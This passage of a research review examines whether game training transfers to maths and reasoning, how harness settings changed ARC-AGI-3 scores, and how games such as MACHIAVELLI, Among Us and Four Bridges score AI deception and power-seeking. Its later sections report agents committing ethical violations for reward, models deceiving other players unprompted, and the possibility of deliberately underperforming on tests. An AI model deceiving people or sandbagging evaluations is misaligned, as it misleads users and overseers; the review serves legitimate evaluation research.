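However, besides the rules of Snake, the prompts included advice written by GPT-4o, such as to calculate the distance to the nearest apple. Without this advice, Snake training raised the mathematics score by only 0.3 points, although it still raised the geometry score by 5.3 and the score on block scenes by 25.5. Some of the transfer to mathematics may therefore come from practising calculations that were suggested in the prompts but that Snake itself does not require.

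Xie and colleagues also report that their game-trained model beat one trained specifically on mathematics by 28.7 points in geometry. Nearly all of that lead comes from one test, on which the mathematics model scored 3.8 and the untrained model scored 45.6. A score so far below the untrained model's suggests that the mathematics model was giving answers in a form the test could not read. On the other geometry test, the mathematics model was 2.1 points ahead of the game-trained model.

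The ViGaL model also played seven unfamiliar Atari games and raised its total score from 1,253 to 2,251. Ms. Pac-Man accounts for 700 of those extra points. In Breakout its score fell from 9 to 0, and in Pong it lost as heavily as before.

*Game-RL* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used many more games, 30 in all, but its models answered questions about the games instead of playing them. A question might show a Sokoban position and ask where the player will be after a series of moves. The researchers made about 140,000 questions, using a program that runs each game's code to find the answers.

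An earlier version of the paper, *Code2Logic* (2025), reports that training on these questions raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average score by 2.33 points across seven outside tests of visual reasoning. On games held out of training, its score rose from 27.1 to 30.5, far below the human score of 81.6. The researchers also varied the number of games while keeping the number of questions at about 5,000. More variety helped a smaller model, but only slightly. Its largest gains came from training on 20 games and were 1.8 points on unseen games and 1.2 on outside tests.

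### From poker to competition mathematics

The largest reported gains in mathematics come from training on text games. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simple bargaining game and Kuhn poker, which has three cards and one round of betting. Each model played against itself, so its opponent improved along with it.

Training on games might help with mathematics because both can involve comparing cases. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling, so folding is better. The models increasingly compared cases this way, and did the same in mathematics problems. The table shows average scores on eight tests, mostly of mathematics. For comparison, the researchers also trained models to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model.

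| Starting model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The three models that gained 8 points or more are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. Llama, which had already been trained to do so, gained 2.0 points, and the DeepSeek model, which had been trained to reason, gained 1.4.

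Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, used the same three games and tried to reward reasoning that would be useful elsewhere. Winning does not distinguish a general method from a rule of thumb about poker, so they had GPT-4 grade the reasoning and changed the training signal to

A · φ + 0.2 · ψ

where A measures how much better the result was than expected, φ runs from 0 for reasoning tied to the game to 1 for abstract reasoning, and ψ runs from −1 to 1 depending on whether the reasoning improves over the game. If A is 0.8 and both grades are 1, the signal is 1.0. If the model wins in the same way but both grades are 0, the signal is 0 and training ignores the win.

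The method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's scores on all nine tests, including from 67.9 to 77.9 on HumanEval, a programming test. But the gains may not come from the games alone. GPT-4 was told to consider whether the reasoning would carry over to fields such as mathematics and coding, so the training directly favoured reasoning that looked suitable for the tests.

Feng and colleagues report that training on all three games beat training on any single game on six of the nine tests, though one of the six was a four-way tie. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 problems, the three-game model scored 20.0 percent and the best single-game models 13.3 percent, a difference of two problems. These results are therefore weak evidence that variety helps, though they agree with those from Game-RL.

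Feng and colleagues also reran SPIRAL with the same 4-billion-parameter base model. The trained model gained an average of about 4.4 points on the original eight tests, compared with 10.5 in SPIRAL's own report, and it did worse than the base model on one mathematics competition.

### New skills or old ones?

Training can raise a model's score by teaching it a new skill or by getting it to use one it already had. Researchers call the second elicitation. The difference matters for risk because tests of the original model would have underestimated an elicited skill.

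Some evidence for elicitation comes from training with meaningless rewards. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues rewarded a mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, at random. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, the model's score on a set of 500 mathematics problems rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when it was rewarded for correct answers. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so they could not have taught the model mathematics.

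Researchers disagree about the cause. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a standard safeguard that limits how far a single update can change the model. They argue that clipping can push a model towards what it already tends to do, which for this model is to reason in the style of computer code. Others suspect that the model memorised the answers. When given the first 60 percent of each problem, the Qwen model could complete the rest for 54.6 percent of the problems, while a Llama model could do so for 3.8 percent. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that training with such rewards makes Qwen models retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) notes that these models' starting scores depend heavily on the prompt's layout.

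The gains were small or negative for the Llama and OLMo-2 models that Shao and colleagues tested, and they largely vanished on a newer competition. But random rewards can improve other models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training a version of OLMo-2 with random rewards on prompts that asked it to solve a mathematics problem but contained random tokens in place of the problem. Its accuracy on real mathematics questions rose from 20.5 percent to as much as 68.5 percent. A model can therefore improve greatly at mathematics without training on any mathematics problems, as the game-training studies also report.

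Two of those studies included controls for this. Random labels gave ViGaL almost no benefit, and SPIRAL's models did not improve when they trained against an opponent that moved at random, so random rewards do not explain their gains. But the controls cannot rule out that correct rewards drew out abilities the models already had. For example, rewarding good moves in Snake could strengthen careful reasoning that the model had already learned.

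Other results in these studies suggest that this happens. SPIRAL's base model won 18.7 percent of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games. After training on three of them it won 59.5 percent, but a version with ordinary instruction training and none of this game practice already won 57.6 percent. In the dice game Pig, the base model won 0.2 percent of its matches, and training on any one of the three other games raised this above 97 percent, so the base model had probably been failing at something basic. Similarly, two models that started from the same model as ViGaL but were trained on other reasoning data scored 82.4 and 83.4 on block scenes, about the same as the model trained on Snake.

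Elicitation also helps explain why the studies disagree about mathematics. Base models, which have the most to gain from learning to use what they already know, improved the most. The starting model also seems to matter when the training problems are themselves mathematical. Stojanovski and colleagues trained two models on the same mix of generated mathematics problems. The Qwen model gained 9.7 points on the MATH benchmark, while the Llama model gained 1.1 despite training for more steps.

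The choice of test explains some of the remaining difference in results. A model that already solves nearly 90 percent of GSM8K has little room to improve, while a score on a 30-problem competition test can change by several points through luck. Pictures in the training data seem to matter less. When Xie and colleagues described the Snake board only in words, the mathematics score still rose to 48.5, compared with 49.4 when they included images. But all their tests involved pictures, while *lmgame-Bench* used written problems, so the flat GSM8K score in *lmgame-Bench* does not contradict their result.

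Elicitation is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In ViGaL, training on Snake helped more with questions about coordinates, while training on Rotation helped more with questions about angles and lengths. If training had only encouraged careful reasoning in general, the two games should have had similar effects. Xie and colleagues designed the games to exercise different abilities, and the results are consistent with each game teaching, or at least strengthening, something specific.

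### How far the transfer reaches

In these experiments, training on small games improved models' performance on other games, planning problems, visual reasoning and, less consistently, mathematics and programming. For models that already follow instructions, gains on broad mathematics tests have been about 3 points or less. Almost all of these models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the much larger models that most worry risk assessors.

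None of these studies tested whether training on games improves a dangerous capability such as hacking or long autonomous work. Programming is related to hacking, but HumanEval tests whether a model can write short functions, not whether it can attack a defended system. Programming scores also rose in some cases and fell in others.

The closest thing to a test of deception is Truth and Deception, a game the model had not trained on. SPIRAL's base model won 49.6 percent of its matches against Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the version trained on all three games won 84.0 percent. But training only on tic-tac-toe, which involves no bluffing, raised the figure to 79.9 percent, so most of the improvement cannot be skill at deception learned from poker or bargaining. Training on social games, where lying can help a player win, would be a more direct test.

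To test whether training on games improves hacking, researchers could train one copy of a capable model on games and another on an equal amount of mathematics, then give both copies and the original the same security exercises. If only the game-trained copy improved, the games would have contributed something that mathematics did not. If both copies improved equally, the more likely explanation would be that almost any practice in reasoning brings out hacking ability the model already had. The training need not be expensive. Feng and colleagues' runs took about 30 GPU-hours, plus roughly $100 for grading by GPT-4.

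## ARC-AGI-3: games with unstated rules and goals

Most of the games in these training experiments came with written rules. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, states neither the rules nor the goal of its games. A model has to play to find out what its actions do and what counts as winning. AdA also had to discover hidden rules in XLand, but it was always given its goal and had trained in worlds with the same physics. Chollet co-founded the Foundation, and the benchmark applies his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.

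### What the player faces

Each game in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) is played on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo button and a click on any cell. Nothing changes between turns, so fast reactions are no advantage. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player has learned so far.

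LS20, one of the public games, has no text explaining its rules or goal. The player carries a symbol that has to match a target. Some markers rotate the symbol and others change its colour. The player also has limited energy, which it can restore at single-use refuelling stations.

The designers wanted to test reasoning rather than knowledge. The games rely only on very basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall and that some objects pursue goals. They contain no letters, numbers or recognisable pictures, and no conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, the designers looked for a single program that could solve both. If that program was at most half the combined length of two separate solutions, they considered the games too similar.

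The Foundation published 25 games and kept 110 hidden. It uses 55 of the hidden games to test commercial models through the companies' online services, which carries a small risk of leaks. It guards the other 55 more tightly and uses them for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly rely on different mechanics. That makes them a stricter test than Procgen's held-out levels, which came from the same generator as the training levels.

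Ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and the Foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them completed every level. Half of all attempts took less than 7.4 minutes. So when the Foundation says that humans can solve 100 percent of the games, it means that at least two people completed each game, not that a typical person could complete them all.

### How the score works

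The score, called relative human action efficiency (RHAE), compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed. Exploring a level and carrying out a plan both use actions, but thinking does not.

For each level, the Foundation ranks the testers who completed it by their number of actions and takes the middle one (the third of four or five, for example) as the baseline. If that person took h actions and the model took a, the level score is

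S = min(1.15, h / a)²

A model that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 percent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 percent. The figure 1.15 limits the credit for beating the baseline. (The Foundation describes the maximum as 115 percent, but its formula squares the limit, which allows about 132 percent.) The score for a game is

E = min(Σ l over completed levels, Σ l · S over completed levels) / Σ l over all levels

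where l is the number of the level, so that level 5 counts five times as much as level 1. The first term stops a model from making up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. The final score is the average over all games.

Suppose a game has five levels with a baseline of 10 actions each, and an agent completes only the first three.

| Level | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Contribution |
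|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 40 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | not completed | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The contributions add up to 1.6875 out of 15, so the agent scores 11.25 percent even though it finished three of the five levels. It would have scored 40 percent if it had completed those levels in 10 actions each. An agent that finished all five levels with twice the baseline number of actions would score 25 percent.

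A model can therefore succeed at much of the test and still score low, and 100 percent is a demanding standard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent. OpenAI also points out that models are not told how the test scores them, so they have no particular reason to use fewer actions.

### From 0.5 percent to 100 percent

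When the benchmark was released, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the leading models, with 0.5 percent on the hidden games. A small neural network had won a 2025 contest with 12.6 percent, though on three different hidden games. It learned which actions would change the picture and used this to guide its trial and error.

Scores then rose very quickly. The table combines the Foundation's figures with those that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports from the results the Foundation released on 4 December. The provider adapter is a second harness, which lets a model keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

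| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The 97.7 percent score for Claude Fable 5.2 comes from an ARC Prize table that lists one score per model without naming the harness. It is presumably an adapter result, since it is so far above the model's standard score.

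The standard test also changed slightly over the period. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* announced a score of 1.5 percent for that model, and the same thread linked to a new default prompt that explicitly said models could carry notes forward. That change may explain some of the later improvement, but it can hardly account for a rise to 81 percent.

The best models seem to have succeeded by writing down the rules compactly. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that ARC Prize attributed Claude Opus 5's lead in July to stronger logical reasoning. The model had translated some of the games into algebra, with equations for reflections. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model completed five public games that no model had beaten before.

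ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes how GPT-6 Astra invented its own shorthand to record each game's rules and current state. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels. However, its best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its human testers around $20 per game or less.

### What the harness threw away

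In the original tests, the Foundation gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, and described this as testing without a harness. But some software still had to control how much of its earlier play each model could see.

OpenAI investigated this harness because GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing problems in mathematics but scored only 7.8 percent on small puzzle games. It found two causes of the low score. First, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Second, the harness deleted the oldest part of the record once it grew past 175,000 characters. One grid has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 grids, while a single level of the public game VC33 takes about 50 actions.

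OpenAI then switched on two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. One retains the model's reasoning between actions, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material instead of deleting it. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize replied that its standard setup leaves out company-specific settings to keep comparisons fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. This is reasonable for comparing models under the same restriction, but it is a poor way to find out what a model can do, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 Sol to rely on its earlier reasoning and sold it with that memory intact. The higher figure matters more for risk assessment, since anyone who misuses a model can choose the harness.

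By September ARC Prize was reporting results with both harnesses. With the standard harness, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort and 62.7 percent at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4 and 99.9 percent at every setting from medium to maximum. More reasoning on each turn had apparently been making up for some of the lost memory. It also reduced the cost of the standard test from $48,000 at medium effort to $26,000 at maximum, because Astra solved the games in fewer actions.

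Astra needed an adapter that preserves its reasoning to reach 99.9 percent, but it was also a much better player than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol had the same kind of memory in OpenAI's test and scored only 38.3 percent, on easier games. The adapter contains no hints about the games and cannot have produced Astra's score by itself, although *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) credits it rather than the model.

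### Writing the rules as a program

Other researchers changed how a model works on a game, as well as how much it remembers. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness in which the model writes its understanding of a game as a computer program. The organisers of the general game playing competitions supplied such a description, but here the model has to produce it from experience, which is close to the challenge Genesereth and Björnsson set in 2013.

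The program takes the current picture and an action and predicts the next picture. The harness replays every past move through the program and lists the wrong predictions, and the model revises the program until every prediction is correct. The model can then use the program to search for a series of actions that would complete the level or test an uncertain rule. Neither the replay nor the search uses any actions in the real game. The harness then carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch, it cancels the rest of the plan and shows the model what happened.

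In LS20, for instance, the program might predict that an orange symbol will stay orange when the player moves onto a certain marker. If the symbol turns blue, the harness stops. The model then adds a rule about colour, checks the revised program against all earlier moves, and makes another plan.

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema on the 25 public games and compared it with two coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, which already let a model keep notes and run programs.

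| Model | Coding tool | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

With the Foundation's basic harness, the scores ranged from 1.2 to 20.2 percent. Ordinary coding tools therefore also raised scores substantially, and Schema added another 34 to 41 points. With Schema, Claude Fable 5 completed all 183 levels in 57 percent as many actions as the human baseline.

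Zeng and colleagues removed parts of Schema one at a time to see which mattered. They ran these tests with Claude Opus 4.8 on the ten games where people had needed the most actions.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| Rules written in ordinary prose | 58.8% |
| No replay of past moves | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| No checking while carrying out a plan | 52.4% |

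Every part helped, but the ranking of the weaker versions is less certain because one game can move the ten-game average by up to 10 points.

On one LS20 level, an agent that did not check its predictions while carrying out a plan wrongly assumed that refuelling stations were reusable. It continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. On another LS20 level, an agent without the search had a program of the rules that passed all 252 checks against past moves, but it planned its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full version. In CN04, a game about fitting pieces together, the agent that kept its rules in prose repeatedly went back over the same questions and took 1,219 actions on one level instead of 279.

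The scores near 100 percent warrant some caution because the games were public. The Foundation refuses to count results on them, and to show why, it released a program that scores 100 percent by replaying human moves. Zeng and colleagues could also see these games while they developed Schema. For the results they first announced in July, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, they reran any game that scored below 80 with a second model or setting and kept the higher score. The later results in the table are for single configurations. The comparison between harnesses is more reliable than the absolute scores because the models and games were the same.

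Schema also suits these games unusually well because a short program can describe each one exactly, and an action in a given situation always has the same effect. Outside games, a harness that cancelled the plan after every unexpected result might make little progress.

### Were the low scores a lack of ability?

The Foundation had considered harnesses before the release and decided not to use them for official scores. It had hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. One harness came from a Duke University team that included Fox and Wang, whose searchable log also raised scores on NetHack. With Claude Opus 4.6, the Duke harness raised the score on a version of the game TR87 from 0 to 97.1 percent but left the score on BP35 at 0.

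This example shows that the benefit of a harness can be very uneven across unfamiliar games. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games that the researchers had worked with, yet the harness worked extremely well on one of them. The example is therefore weak evidence for the Foundation's conclusion that success on the games a harness was built for does not carry over to unseen ones. It also shows, as the Foundation accepts, that a model that scored 0.5 percent overall could read the grids and use the controls.

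ARC Prize later examined the models' reasoning for causes of failure. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, its team wrote a correct strategy for each public game and had coding agents compare it with the logs. Across 160 runs, the team found three systematic errors, which The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* presents as the explanation for scores below 1 percent. However, OpenAI saw similar confusion in GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts and traced much of it to the harness settings. Readers can't tell from a log of confused reasoning alone whether the model reasoned badly or had lost access to what it worked out a few moves earlier.

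The test setup clearly hid a lot of ability. GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled without any change to the model, and Claude Opus 4.8 went from 1.5 percent on the hidden games to 86 percent on the public ones with Schema. The public games are easier, but not by enough to explain that gap. Shevlane and colleagues give an earlier example of the same problem, in which GPT-3 reasoned much better when prompted to work step by step.

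GPT-5.6 Sol also lacked some ability, since it remained below OpenAI's estimate for the average human tester even with its memory restored. The best score on the standard harness then rose from 7.8 percent in early July to 81.2 percent in November, although that harness still did not preserve the models' private reasoning. Part of the improvement may be that newer models write better notes, since a dense shorthand like Astra's is especially useful when a model can keep nothing else.

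### Did the models practise on similar games?

A model could also have improved because its developers trained it on games like these. The Foundation believes this happened, by accident or design, with the two earlier versions of ARC. A developer can have a model invent and solve new puzzles in the same style, then check the answers with a program and train on the reasoning that led to correct ones. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles, so almost any test puzzle will resemble one the model has practised. Chollet would attribute the resulting skill to that practice rather than to a general ability to learn new tasks.

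The Foundation's evidence comes from a reasoning log of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and it referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. ARC puzzles must have been well represented in the training data. The log doesn't show that Google generated millions more, or how much the exposure raised the score.

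ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for because the hidden games differ from the public ones. Developers can still study the 25 public games and write others with the same grids and controls and no instructions. The Foundation tries to discount systems prepared specifically for its test, but it can see only how a commercial model behaves, not what went into its training.

Leaks of the hidden games through the companies' servers cannot explain high scores in the Foundation's open competition, because competing systems had to run without internet access. The winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56 percent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the contest's public leaderboard. This entry runs a compressed version of an open Chinese model on a single graphics card. Its agents try short series of actions, then save confirmed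 rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts in files. Frieder did not train the model on the test games.

These entries show that a system can score highly without a secret frontier model. They are weaker evidence of general learning, because the teams designed their systems for this benchmark. One of Frieder's two selected entries also switched to a version of the model with further reinforcement learning after six hours of play.

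Commercial models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 can differ widely on ARC-AGI-3. In ARC Prize's table, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9 percent on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4 percent on ARC-AGI-3, while Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7 and 2.6 percent. Skill at static puzzles is evidently not enough for ARC-AGI-3. Sonnet may have had practice at similar games, but it may equally have had more training in other kinds of long tasks, or a harness that preserved its reasoning.

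ARC Prize could help explain the rise by publishing each model's score on every hidden game, along with a measure of how closely the game resembles the public ones. Its test for shared solution programs could supply that measure. If practice on similar games explains the rise, models should score highest on the hidden games most like the public ones. The comparison would have to use the standard harness, because nearly every score with Astra and the adapter is 100 percent, leaving too little variation to show a pattern.

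In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a long-standing critic of language models, finds Astra's use of explicit symbolic rules impressive but calls its robustness the key unknown. Games in a different format are one way to test robustness.

### Hidden rules in other formats

DiG-bench, which Battleday and colleagues released in August 2026, also hides its rules and winning conditions, but its games consist of short strings of letters, numbers and symbols. In one, the player submits strings to find out whether they satisfy a secret rule, then classifies new ones, losing a life for each mistake. At least one person solved every game on the first attempt. The best model in the original tests won 71.4 percent of all games and 40 percent of those in the two hardest of seven tiers.

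Zeng and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on the 21 public games, with and without Schema. If practice on coloured grids were the main reason for the model's success, it should have struggled here.

| Reasoning effort | Games won, basic harness | Games won, Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 11 | 19 |
| High | 16 | 20 |
| Maximum | 19 | 21 |

The most useful result for this question is that Astra won 19 games without Schema, which suggests that its ability to discover rules doesn't depend on how ARC-AGI-3 looks. The evidence is limited because there were only 21 games, and OpenAI could have trained Astra on text puzzles with hidden rules too. DiG-bench also shares deeper features with ARC-AGI-3, such as small worlds with exact rules and a clear sign of success.

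Schema also reduced mistakes. At medium effort, Astra lost 34 lives with it and 96 without it. Outside games, avoiding mistakes matters more than the number of wins, because an agent in an unfamiliar computer system may not get a second attempt after a bad guess.

MazeBench, by Pappas and Pappas (2026), tests whether an agent can keep using what it has learned. Players explore and collect gems over tens of thousands of moves, far more than an ARC-AGI-3 game requires. According to Zeng and colleagues, Astra with Schema matched the median of the top 50 human players, a much higher standard than that set by ARC-AGI-3's ordinary testers. With Codex alone, Astra collected fewer gems, even though Codex let it keep notes and write programs.

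## Games that score deception and power-seeking

ARC-AGI-3 and DiG-bench measure how well a system works out the rules of a game. Other researchers score how a system treats the characters and players it meets, including whether it lies to, harms or gains power over them. These scores seem more relevant to risk, since deception and manipulation are on Shevlane and colleagues' list of dangerous capabilities. But many of these games reward lying, so it is unclear what success at lying in them is evidence of.

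### Adventure games with moral labels

In 2023, Pan and colleagues released MACHIAVELLI, a set of 134 text adventure games with about 572,000 scenes. In each scene, the player reads a passage and chooses from a list of actions. Pan and colleagues had a language model label most of the scenes after finding it more accurate than human annotators. According to *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the labels mark 13 kinds of ethical violation, such as deception, theft and killing, as well as actions that make other characters worse off. They also track the player's power, which includes money, physical energy and social influence.

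An agent's score for each behaviour is its total as a percentage of a random player's. If a random player deceives 20 times per game and an agent deceives 28 times, the agent scores 140 for deception.

Mujtaba and colleagues repeated the main comparison on ten of the games. They trained a separate specialist agent on each game, like most Atari agents. Scores are percentages of the available points.

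| Player | Points | Deception | Power | All violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 12.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Agent trained for points | 29.7 | 142 | 164 | 162 |
| Agent trained with an "artificial conscience" | 27.7 | 98 | 106 | 106 |
| Agent trained for points, then steered | 15.6 | 79 | 96 | 100 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | 12.8 | 107 | 101 | 104 |

The artificial conscience is a classifier that flags harmful actions during training and lowers the value that the agent gives them. Steering leaves the trained agent as it is and changes its choices during play:

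π(a) = (1 − α) · P_agent(a) + α · P_classifier(a)

Here π(a) is the final probability of action a, and α sets how much influence the classifier has. Suppose the agent would lie with a probability of 80 percent, and a classifier that disfavours deception gives the lie 10 percent. With α at 0.5, as in the table, the agent lies 45 percent of the time. (The steered agent's deception score comes from a version steered away from deception. Its other scores are averages over versions steered away from different behaviours.)

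Training an agent for points alone produced 62 percent more violations than random play. The agent pursued the goal its designers had rewarded, unlike the CoinRun agent that ran past the coin, and the games awarded points for some harmful actions. The figures from Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that most of the harm was avoidable, although they call the trade-off between reward and ethics necessary. The artificial conscience removed about nine tenths of the extra violations and lowered the agent's score by only 2 points, from 30 to 28. Pan and colleagues had also concluded that agents could be both competent and moral.

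The scores add up violations over a whole game, so an agent that survives longer may commit more of them just because it makes more choices. Reducing one harm can also increase another. Agents that killed less tended to deceive and spy more, probably because lying is often the milder alternative to violence in a scene. Steering can undo earlier safety training. When Mujtaba and colleagues steered the conscience-trained agents towards deception, those agents became nearly as deceptive as the ones trained only for points.

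*TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 25 text adventures that Infocom published in the 1980s. Players type commands instead of choosing from a list. The progress score is the share of essential checkpoints that a model reaches within 500 steps. The harm score adds up the severity of its harmful actions, including any that the story might justify.

GPT-5 made the most progress without hints, at 38 percent, and had a harm score of 17. Grok 4 reached 31 percent with a harm score of 30. GPT-OSS 120B reached 12 percent but had the second-highest harm score, 21. Across the 12 models in the main results, the rank correlation between progress and harm is about 0.40, which is not statistically significant with so few models. The link may be weaker than in MACHIAVELLI because nobody had trained these models to score points in the games.

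### Hidden-role games

In the video game Among Us, a few players, the impostors, secretly try to kill the others, the crewmates. The paper *Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) presents a text version for language models, with five crewmates and two impostors on a spaceship. When someone finds a body or calls a meeting, the players discuss who is guilty and vote to eject a suspect. The crewmates win if they finish their tasks or eject both impostors. The impostors win if they kill enough crewmates or if time runs out.

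Each model has one rating as an impostor, called deception Elo, and another as a crewmate, called detection Elo. Elo is the rating system used in chess. An impostor's expected chance of winning is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R_i) / 400))

where R_i is its rating and R_c is the crewmates' average rating. After the game, its rating changes by 32 · (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. An impostor rated 1,600 has a 64 percent chance against crewmates who average 1,500. It gains about 12 points if it wins and loses about 20 if it doesn't.

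Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models available in April 2025. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were much better than the other models at deceiving as impostors, but when they played as crewmates, they were only about as good at catching impostors as smaller models and those without reasoning training.

That gap would matter if people relied on AI systems to police one another. However, the ratings measure winning, which depends only partly on deception. An impostor can win by killing in an empty room, or because the crewmates are slow at their tasks. In the data that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso analysed, 77 percent of actions involved no speech, although some of these, such as pretending to do a task, can also mislead.

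They also tested whether a simple classifier could detect deception from a model's internal activity. They trained it on examples of a model instructed to be honest or dishonest, then applied it to Among Us. Given a random deceptive step and a random honest one, it would rank the deceptive step higher about 99 percent of the time. The classifier transferred very well to a new setting, but it may partly have detected that the model was playing an impostor, since the prompt states the player's role.

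Werewolf is a party game with a similar structure. In February 2026, Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's data science platform, added it to Game Arena, a public site where AI models compete. Kelly (2026) explains the safety reasons in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*. Models play both villagers and werewolves, so testers can measure how well a model detects manipulation and how well it deceives, without real-world consequences.

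Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top two places in Werewolf in January 2026. They also led the site's chess rankings, so general strategic ability may explain much of their success. The ranking in Kelly's announcement gives each model a single Werewolf rating, so readers cannot tell whether a model did well by lying or by catching liars.

### Skill or disposition?

A model that lies while playing a werewolf is following the rules of the game, like a poker player who bluffs. Critics can object that these games therefore show nothing about whether a model would deceive its users. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso accept that their game measures the ability to deceive, which they distinguish from the willingness to deceive.

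Assigning a model a deceptive role is a reasonable way to test how well it can deceive. Someone who wants to use a model for fraud will tell it to lie, so a tendency not to lie unprompted may offer little protection. The role also helps testers find out what the model can do when it is given a reason to deceive. A low score is harder to interpret than a high one, because the model may have played badly on purpose.

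*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring disposition by giving no player a deceptive role. Four models each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and anyone who enters the fourth, the "death room", loses a point. Only one player knows which room that is. A player alone in a food room earns 2 points, two players who share one earn 1 each, and three or more earn nothing.

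If everyone avoids the death room, at least two players have to share a food room, and the best total is 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 6. If the informed player lures one of the others into the death room, the best total is 2 + 2 + 2 − 1 = 5. Lying therefore lowers the group's best total by a point but can save the liar from having to share. An honest player can still earn 2 points by getting a food room to itself.

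Eight models from 2026 each played the informed role 49 times. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 behaved deceptively every time, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 90 percent of games, and GPT-5.6 Terra in 6 percent. Within the same family, more capable models were not more honest.

Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include staying silent. Grok mostly kept quiet or endorsed a plan that put someone else in the death room, while Fable and Opus usually proposed the death room to another player. The instructions also told the informed player that its knowledge was secret and that it should maximise its score, so the objection partly applies to this game too.

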